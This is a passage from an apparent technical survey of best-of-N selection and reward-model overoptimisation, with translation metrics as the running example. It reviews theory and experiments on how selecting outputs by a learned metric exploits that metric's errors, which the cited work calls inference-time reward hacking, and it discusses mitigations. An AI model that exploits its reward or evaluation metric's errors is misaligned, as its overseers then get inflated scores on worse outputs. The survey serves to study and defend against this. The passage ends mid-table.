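The failure hardly matters with 16 candidates, but with 1,024 the selected text is on average much worse than a single random sample, even though it scores higher on the metric than text selected from fewer candidates. The usual tests of a metric would barely detect this. If a test compares random pairs of candidates, only about 0.2% of the pairs contain a bad candidate, so the failure can lower the metric's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

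Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this dependence on the top of the range with an exact formula, which they credit to earlier work by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues. They replace each score with its rank $u$, from 0 for the generator's lowest-scoring outputs to 1 for its highest. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of the outputs at rank $u$. Then the expected quality of the winner is

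$$V_N=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank. It is flat at $N=1$ and concentrates near $u=1$ as $N$ grows. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the generator's outputs nearly half the time.

The formula holds whenever the candidates are independent samples and no scores tie. If $q(u)$ rises throughout, adding candidates never lowers quality. Quality can start to fall as $N$ grows only if $q(u)$ falls somewhere, and Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of quality against $N$ has no more turning points than $q(u)$ does.

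A downturn confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of outputs has little effect until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 in the example above. So even if quality is still rising at $N=100$ in an experiment, it may fall by $N=1{,}000$.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A downturn can also arise from ordinary errors, without a special class of bad texts, depending on how quickly very large errors become rare. If half of the candidates are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), a good text needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. How strongly a score of 10 indicates good quality therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

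With standard Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is more than 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a text that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, whose density falls by the same factor for each unit increase in size, it is 2.7 times rarer. Under a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, doubling a large error makes it about 16 times rarer, and an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9. The table shows the probability that a text is good, given its score.

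| Distribution of errors | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| Gaussian, twice as wide for bad texts | 45% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting texts by score can fail to raise their average quality when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. The proof assumes that error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail. When a system accepts only texts that score above a threshold, the average quality of the accepted texts then returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score nearly always results from one huge error, so it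 contains almost no information about quality. If the errors are light-tailed instead and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted texts grows without limit.

Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-$N$ when quality has an upper limit. As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the best possible value with independent Gaussian errors, but levels off below it with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the generator's average, so if any $N$ beats random choice, there is a best $N$, beyond which expected quality declines.

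That best $N$ can be very large. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that quality eventually fell for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Independent heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but in the limit they never push expected quality below that of a random sample. Selection can do worse than that if the metric is less reliable on bad texts, as in the last row of the table, because those texts then produce most of the extreme scores. Gui and colleagues prove that when the size of Gaussian errors varies with quality, the winner's quality tends towards whichever level has the largest errors. In one of their simulations where best-of-N failed this way, the score still ordered 83% of candidate pairs correctly. Learned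 metrics plausibly do make larger errors on bad texts, since a strange translation is less likely to resemble anything in the training data.

A score with a fixed range doesn't prevent any of this, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded metric rules out their heavy-tailed result, and a judge that scores from 0 to 100 is bounded. But squeezing a heavy-tailed metric into that range without changing the order would leave every winner the same. In the rare-failure example, too, a bad candidate only has to score slightly higher than the rest to win.

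### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the generator's probability for a text and $p_N(y\mid x)$ is the probability that best-of-N returns it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N\,\|\,p)=\sum_y p_N(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_N(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

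For best-of-N, the ranks give a simple result. The rank of an ordinary sample is uniform and the winner's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so if no two outputs tie, the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, this divergence is 1.84 for 16 candidates and 5.93 for 1,024, so 64 times as many candidates give only about 3.2 times the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* relates quality in its experiments to the square root of this divergence.

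*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact in the ideal case where the generator never produces the same output twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples a system draws, it can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, while the formula grows without limit.

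The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For $\delta$ of one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005 at $N=16$, but at $N=1{,}024$ it is about 2.1, which is too large to be much use. Short sentences often have a few very likely translations, so the real divergence can be well below the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues saw this gap even at around 20 samples for prompts like "What is the capital of France?".

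Beirami and colleagues also show that the selection metric scores the winner of $N$ candidates above a fresh random sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. When ties are rare, the rate is close to this limit however accurate the metric is, at about 94% for 16 candidates. Giving each text a random score would produce the same rate, so a high win rate under the selection metric is no evidence that the texts have improved.

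A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the metric is still reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a metric's scores are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence from the generator by very occasionally producing a text with an enormous score. The average quality can then stay the same. They prove that such output distributions exist, not that best-of-N finds them.

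### Guarantees based on the metric's average error

The models so far assume a particular distribution of errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the metric's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is small on the generator's ordinary outputs. They then ask how much worse best-of-N can be than a target system that produces high-quality texts.

The answer depends on coverage, which measures how often the generator produces the target's texts. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the target's probability for a text, the coverage coefficient is

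$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A target that samples only from the best 1% of the generator's outputs makes each of them 100 times as likely, so $C=100$. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage. With quality and scores between 0 and $R$, Huang and colleagues prove that once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the expected quality lost compared with the target is at most a constant times

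$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Adding candidates shrinks the term with $N$ in the denominator, which is the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the target's texts, but it increases the square-root term, which is the quality lost to the metric's errors.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the metric is perfect except for one output in $N$, which it overrates by $d$, enough to rank it first. Its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2=d^2/N$, so $d=\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. A pool of $N$ contains such an output about 63% of the time, and choosing it can lower quality by up to $d$. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.001 limits this loss to 0.13 at $N=16$ but allows a loss of the entire range at $N=1{,}024$. The same average error allows a larger loss because it can be concentrated in rarer outputs, which a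 larger pool is more likely to contain.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses this much, up to logarithmic factors. They show that with good coverage, the best any selection method can guarantee is a loss of about $\varepsilon$, but in some cases best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ however $N$ is tuned. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, best-of-N then loses 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Tuned best-of-N matches the ideal rate if the target never makes any text much more likely than the generator does. This is a stricter condition than a low $C$, which is only an average.

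The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cutoff and accepts a candidate with probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. One setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, and $N$ controls only the amount of computation. With that setting fixed, the guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 candidates on problems with checkable answers. On school mathematics problems with the generator Mistral-7B, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 12.1% relative to a single sample, while their more cautious method raised it by 4.2%. With the strongest reward model, that caution limited the improvement. Their method raised accuracy by 53.2%, compared with 63.7% for best-of-N, even though they had picked its best setting.

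### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N than the earlier paper. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected text is truly better than a random output of the generator, with ties counting half. They measure the metric's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, roughly the probability that the metric orders two random outputs wrongly. Rescaling the metric changes neither quantity, which suits best-of-N because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so there may be no meaningful numerical quality to recover.

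Coverage now takes the form of the share of the target's probability that exceeds $M$ times the generator's:

$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y\max\{\pi(y\mid x)-M\,p(y\mid x),\,0\}$$

Sriraman and Block prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_N$. They also prove that no method that only samples and scores can guarantee a substantially better result than best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. But if $N$ is too large, the $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ term dominates the bound and the guarantee fails.

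They therefore propose a variant that draws $N$ candidates, keeps the top $1/M$ of them by score, and returns one of these at random. With $N=1{,}024$ and $M=16$, it picks from the top 64. In the rare-failure example, 1,024 candidates include about one bad one on average, so the chance of returning a bad candidate is about 1.6% instead of 64%. The expected quality is about 1.3, compared with −2.38 for ordinary best-of-1,024 and 1.15 for best-of-16. Drawing more candidates no longer increases the risk, but choosing $M$ still requires some idea of how often the metric fails.

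The main danger in both papers is that a metric that is accurate on ordinary outputs can fail on selected ones, and the potential harm grows with $N$. Both remedies separate the number of candidates from the strength of the selection. If every output is either right or wrong, win rate and expected quality are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to optimal.

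Expected quality and win rate differ when quality has many levels, because win rate doesn't reflect how bad a loss is. A translation that reverses the meaning of a medical instruction counts as one loss against a better sentence, and so does one that is slightly clumsy. The cases in which Huang and colleagues show best-of-N to be suboptimal depend on rare outputs that have a large effect on average quality but hardly affect win rate. The choice of measure also affects how the remedies compare, since Sriraman and Block show that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their variant on win rate. Expected quality seems the more suitable measure for translation, because WMT's raters give a major error five times the weight of a minor one.

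### The shape of a real metric's errors

All these results depend on how a metric's errors are distributed among its highest-scoring texts, which can't be derived mathematically. Measurements on reward models are mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, and without independence, light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimising the score will improve quality.

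Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average. For three of the reward models in those combinations, including one with 340 billion parameters, selecting by score lowered quality as soon as there was more than one candidate. In the other 59 combinations the top eighth was better than average, but 32 responses per prompt are too few to reveal a failure that affects one response in 1,000.

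Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers to one mathematics problem. Under the best of their four reward models, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so for that problem the top-scoring answer in a large enough pool would always be correct. A bound based on average error doesn't account for this pattern, and it may be far too pessimistic for a good metric.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the guarantee of Huang and colleagues depends too much on coverage and does not account for how scores are distributed near the maximum. Their method estimates the shape of this upper tail for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

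Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on $N$ would help, with 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that used the correct answers reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. They didn't test Best-of-Tails itself, but their result is a reason to doubt it, because the same set of scores can occur whether the top-scoring texts are good or bad.

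Translations have no single correct answer to check against, so people have to rate them to find out whether the highest-scoring ones are good, and the choice of which translations to rate matters. If one translation in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. But if a search over 1,024 candidates returns a bad translation 64% of the time, the results of ten such searches will almost certainly include at least one.

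## Experiments with a simulated true score

A curve of quality against $N$ takes a great many human ratings, because each value of $N$ selects different texts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoid this cost by simulating the raters. They take a large reward model and declare its score, the gold score, to be the true quality of a response. The experiment has four steps:

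1. Generate pairs of responses to the same prompt and label the one with the higher gold score as better.
2. Train a smaller reward model on these labels to serve as the selection metric.
3. Draw a large pool of candidates for each new prompt and score them all with both models.
4. For each $N$, let the smaller model pick the winner and record both of the winner's scores.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

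Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They trained selection metrics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 simulated comparisons and generated the responses with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. As $N$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the selection metric's own score kept rising. They fitted the gold score with

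$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the last section, $R$ is the average gold score relative to a single random sample, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each metric. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted new results up to $N=60{,}000$ well.

For small $d$ the first term dominates and selection helps, but the second term grows with the square of $d$. The slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that $d$, the two terms cancel and the selected responses are no better than random ones. Because $d$ grows slowly with $N$, the decline spans a wide range of $N$. If the peak is at $N=25$, the gain disappears only at about $N=23{,}000$.

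The Gaussian model in the last section would produce the first term on its own, since expected quality in that model rises almost in proportion to $d$. The second term needs another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to selected responses moving outside the metric's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the metric may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. They did not test this interpretation separately.

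Larger metrics reached higher gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the metric grew. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, metrics of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

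The size of the generator mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less orderly. The next table shows the winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", under a metric with 12 million parameters.

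| $N$ | Selected answer, in brief | Selection metric | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer wins at $N=10$ but no longer wins at $N=30$. In the last row, the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the design.

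### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one on a larger scale. Their gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their selection metrics are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, drew 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts, and recorded the gain in gold score at the best $N$ for each metric.

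This peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest metric, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. Growth is so slow that, on the fitted curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to about 1.2 billion raises the peak only as much as going from 600 to 300,000. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels, although the fit was a little worse.

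Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the divergence and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $K$ is the smaller term, the search is too weak to use everything the metric has learned. If the data term is smaller, searching harder cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. They therefore recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, whose divergence is about $\log N-1$, this means increasing $N$ roughly in proportion to the amount of data. But nobody knows $p$ for a real metric, so the rule does not give a value for $N$.

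### Choosing how hard to select

Developers can measure which $N$ is best if they have the true scores of some outputs. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their gold score comes from a model trained on human preferences. They took most of their set-up from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), where the gold model has 7 billion parameters and the selection metrics agree with it on 60–75% of held-out comparisons. Khalaf and colleagues trained metrics with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses per prompt.

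The rise and fall appeared even without label noise, but it was more pronounced with noise and clearer for metrics trained on less data. In some runs the gold score fell as soon as there was more than one candidate, so the best choice was not to select. In a few others it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large $N$. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with more training data the errors may appear at smaller $N$, which would explain an immediate decline. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data helps.

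Their method for choosing $N$, HedgeTune, estimates the curve $q(u)$ from the last section, the average true quality at each score rank, and looks for the $N$ at which the winner's expected quality stops changing:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

The factor $1+N\log u$ is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/N}$. At $N=16$, slightly increasing $N$ makes outputs in the top 6% more likely to be selected and all others less likely. The best $N$ is where the effects of these two changes on expected quality cancel. In a toy example where quality peaks at rank 0.92, expected quality rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 with 80.

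The method assumes that there is only one such point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the quality curve turns at most once for any bounded true score, but this is too strong. If $q(u)=u-u^{10}+u^{100}$, the winner's expected quality is

$$\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{N}{N+10}+\frac{N}{N+100}$$

The true score rises from 0.42 at $N=1$ to 0.55 at $N=4$, falls to 0.45 at $N=26$, and climbs to 0.92 at $N=1{,}000$. This is consistent with the theorem of Gui and colleagues, because $q(u)$ also changes direction twice. On such a curve, HedgeTune could select $N=26$, the bottom of the dip, so plotting the whole curve is safer than solving for one point.

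An alternative to reducing $N$ is soft best-of-N, which returns candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows, soft best-of-N approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the invented hangover example, where five candidates score from 0.71 to 0.83, best-of-N always returns the tomcat translation. With $\lambda=20$, soft best-of-N returns it 44% of the time and one of the three hangover translations 52% of the time.

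HedgeTune can also set $\lambda$. At the best value, score and true quality are on average uncorrelated among the texts that soft best-of-N returns from a pool. If they were still positively correlated, a larger $\lambda$ would improve average true quality.

A related method, Best-of-Poisson, picks the number of candidates at random around a chosen average. For a given average rank of the returned text, the method's divergence from the generator is within 0.007 of the lowest possible.

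In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the order of the top 5% of 60,000 summaries of a single post. Once $N$ reached about 50, well-tuned soft best-of-N beat plain best-of-N by around 10%. With the trained metrics, it reached the same peak as plain best-of-N and then stayed almost flat as $N$ increased. So it mainly protects against choosing too large an $N$, and a developer who already knows the best $N$ would gain little from it.

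Both kinds of tuning need true scores for a sample of outputs. So does the method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines several models and sets their weights using a small number of gold-scored samples.

### Subtracting unfamiliarity from the score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the individual responses on which the metric is likely to be wrong. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses from the generator. The predictor does this well for responses like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones. Its squared error $U(x,y)$ therefore measures how unfamiliar a response is, and the system selects the candidate with the highest value of

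$$M(x,y)-\lambda\,U(x,y)$$

Training the predictor needs prompts but no human labels. At test time, computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward score.

The true score in these experiments is whether a response gives the right answer to the problem, so no gold model is involved. Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 responses per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which is harder, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

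| Task | Reward model (plain best-of-N) | Unfamiliarity penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The combination beat plain best-of-N on all three tasks, even when plain best-of-N used its best $N$. On GSM8K it also resisted the decline better than soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and the cautious method of Huang and colleagues. It did not remove the decline completely. On the two harder tasks, selecting the most ordinary response using the penalty alone worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model.

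The penalty has to use features that the metric relies on. With a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ was 81.0% when the predictor learned those features, but only 74.9% when it learned features from a random network. A more powerful predictor also did worse, apparently because it could reproduce the features of unusual responses too.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting rather than better reasoning. The prompt required the final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues explain that many GSM8K responses contained the right answer but not in that form. The penalty filters such responses out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short program could check the format directly, so comparing the penalty with best-of-N among only the responses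 that pass this check would show more clearly how much the penalty adds.

Gui and colleagues used two of the same tasks and found much less harm. They used four reward models to score 256 answers per problem from a larger generator. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none led to a statistically clear decline on GSM8K or MATH-500. The steep falls that Yu and colleagues found therefore can't be typical of best-of-N on mathematics, and probably depend on their reward model and answer format.

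### Weaknesses of a simulated truth

A gold model also makes mistakes, as the pothole answer shows. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the selection metric both overrate long answers, a search that favours length raises both scores, so the harm appears as an improvement in the results.

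The training data also gives the selection metric an advantage. In all three experiments with a gold model, the metric is trained on the gold model's labels for responses much like those it later ranks. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how well a metric's accuracy predicted the quality lost under best-of-N, both for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data and for reward models trained on different data. The correlation was much lower when the training data differed. The smooth relationship between better metrics and better selected responses may therefore depend partly on the shared data.

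Architecture seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues built both models on GPT-3, while Aouad and colleagues used different model families and still found a smooth relationship between training data and peak quality. But their metrics also learned from the gold model's labels, so the two experiments don't separate the effects of architecture and shared labels.

Other features of the design exaggerate the problem. A metric with 3 or 12 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and few developers would generate 60,000 candidates for one input. The simulations are therefore better evidence that over-optimisation can happen and of what makes it worse than of how often it happens in practice.

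Checkable answers avoid the gold model's errors, but they only cover tasks with a clear right answer, and the results can depend on small details of the set-up. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the answer without the question, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at $N=4$ and was 6 percentage points lower by $N=256$. Missing information alone doesn't explain this, because the clear decline disappeared when they kept a masked question in the input.

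### What carries over to translation

The fitted constants and the location of the peak don't carry over to translation. A source sentence restricts its translations far more than a chat prompt restricts its responses, so a pool of 100 translations may contain fewer distinct candidates and apply less optimisation pressure. But translation metrics like CometKiwi are trained on ratings of many systems' outputs, whereas the simulated metrics are trained on ratings of the generator's own outputs. A translation metric's training data may therefore be less similar to the texts it has to rank, which would make the peak come earlier.

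The general pattern is more likely to hold: the selected text can get worse while its score rises, and a more accurate metric usually allows a harder search before this happens. In both settings, the metric is a model trained on few examples of the kind of text a search selects. Quality also falls at large $N$ when answers can be checked, so the loss doesn't depend on using a simulated true score.

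A penalty on unfamiliarity would probably catch only some translation errors. Yu and colleagues prove that it helps in a simplified setting where the metric is wrong only about features that ordinary responses don't have. A garbled or invented sentence might have such features. The "powerful cat" translation would not if the generator produces it often, because it would then be familiar to the predictor.

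HedgeTune would work for translation in principle, but people would have to rate many high-scoring candidates, which are rare in a random sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest replacing the true score with a prompted judge or a reward model that takes more compute. That would cost less than human ratings, but it would tune $N$ to the substitute's scores. If the substitute shares the selection metric's errors, the chosen $N$ would be too high.

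## Experiments that check the chosen text with other metrics

After optimising one metric, researchers can score the selected texts with other metrics that the search didn't use. This is far cheaper than human rating. The other scores should usually rise too if selection has improved the texts. They should stay flat or fall if the search has mostly exploited errors in its own metric, provided that the other metrics don't make the same errors.

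### Reference-based scores of directly optimised text

Deutsch and colleagues ran this check on their three searches: beam search on Prism-src, reranking with COMET-QE, and greedy sentence selection with QuestEval. For translation they used the 2019 WMT data, which covers 18 language pairs. The candidates they reranked with COMET-QE came from Facebook's competition system, which translates between English and either German or Russian. For summarisation they used SummEval and REALSumm, two collections of system summaries of news articles. The datasets for both tasks include human references, so they could score every text with reference-based metrics too, mainly BLEURT for translations and ROUGE for summaries.

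All three searches beat every other system under the metric they optimised, by 38% for COMET-QE on German to English. Under the reference-based metrics, the same texts were often average or worse. Under BLEURT, the Prism-src translations ranked in the middle of the competition entries. The QuestEval summaries scored among the lowest on REALSumm under ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs.

The search isn't responsible for all of this. Prism-src's own model is a mediocre translator, so its output would be average even if nobody had used it as a metric. The COMET-QE result is more informative because its candidates came from a strong system. But Deutsch and colleagues report only how the reranked translations rank among the competition entries. To isolate the effect of reranking, they would also need to report how far those translations differ in quality from the ones Facebook's system would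 have picked itself. They also had no human ratings, because a fair comparison would have required raters to judge all the other systems' outputs again.

The human references scored below the optimised texts in every setting, which is unsurprising, but they also scored below many systems that had not optimised against the metric. For German to English, only one competition entry had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations. Nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval.

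Deutsch and colleagues suspect that training data is the cause. Prism-src learned from the same kind of data as the translation systems it scores, and QuestEval's question weighting learned from the same news summaries as the summarisation systems. Models with similar training make similar choices and mistakes, while people write more freely. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, perhaps because it learned from human ratings, including some of human translations. A metric isn't always wrong to score a reference below a system, because WMT's raters have since placed some systems above the references. But error is harder to rule out when a metric scores almost every system in a competition above the human translator.

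### Similarity to the metric's own best output

If a metric is in effect a generator, its scores might only measure how closely a text resembles what that generator would write. To test this, Deutsch and colleagues used the optimised text as the reference. They scored each system's outputs against it with a reference-based metric, then correlated the results with the systems' reference-free scores.

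With BERTScore, which compares texts using token vectors, the average correlation was 0.95 for Prism-src over 16 language pairs and 0.92 for COMET-QE over four. For QuestEval, it was 0.88 with QAEval, a metric based on whether the summary answers questions about the reference. Other combinations gave weaker results. With BLEURT, the average for Prism-src fell to 0.86, and the correlation for French to German was only 0.16.

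Deutsch and colleagues conclude that using these metrics is roughly equivalent to comparing systems' translations with a machine-written reference. This would mean that a translation better than the reference loses points for differing from it. The correlations are consistent with this conclusion, but an accurate metric could also produce them, because good systems' translations resemble any decent translation more than bad systems' do. Similarity to the optimised text therefore partly measures quality. Repeating the calculation with the human reference would have shown how much of the correlation is specific to the metric's own output.

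An earlier paper, *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021), looked for harm from this kind of bias and didn't find it. The team retrained Prism's model in several sizes and used it to rank the 2019 systems. System scores from the largest version, with 1.8 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.883 with human ratings, not significantly different from BLEU's 0.911. That version ranked only around the median as a translator by BLEU, so it could rank systems that translated better than it did.

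For each language pair, Agrawal and colleagues found the system whose translations were closest to their own model's and the one whose translations were furthest away. A metric biased towards its own model's translations should rank the closest system higher than people do and the furthest one lower. Their model ranked both kinds of system sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they found no sign of a strong bias. They suggest that their multilingual model's translations were unlike those of most competing systems, so no system was close enough to benefit.

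Deutsch and colleagues reply that the high correlations do show a bias, and that Agrawal and colleagues only failed to find evidence that it distorted the rankings. The two results are compatible, because none of the ranked systems had searched for text with a high Prism-src score. A metric can rank ordinary systems fairly and still overrate a text chosen to maximise it. For example, the beam search output of Agrawal and colleagues' model would score near the top under the model's own probabilities, but it ranks in the middle by BLEU.

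The quality of the underlying model also matters. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the multilingual model with a competition-grade English–German translator, the metric's correlation with human ratings for that pair rose from 0.730 to 0.913. Maximising that metric would mean running a very good translation system.

Deutsch and colleagues advise keeping reference-free metrics for diagnosis, and give the example of perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity indicates fluency reasonably well, but a developer who tried to minimise it would end up with the sentences the language model rates most probable. They approve of using QE metrics to flag translations that need correction or contain hateful text that the source doesn't. They also accept that some qualities, such as a summary's faithfulness to its article, have to be judged without a reference.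 Their experiments give good reason not to compare systems by a metric that one of them has optimised. The case against using a reference-free metric to compare systems that haven't optimised it is weaker, given Agrawal and colleagues' results.

### Metric interference

A natural precaution is to optimise one metric and report another. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is enough. The paper defines metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to produce the output and to evaluate it.

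Pombal and colleagues' main experiment uses Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation. The model generated 20 candidates for each segment of the WMT 2023 test sets, sampling only tokens with a probability of at least 2%. They then selected one candidate by MBR decoding with COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which uses no metric. The table gives part of their English–Chinese results. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for everything else.

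| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
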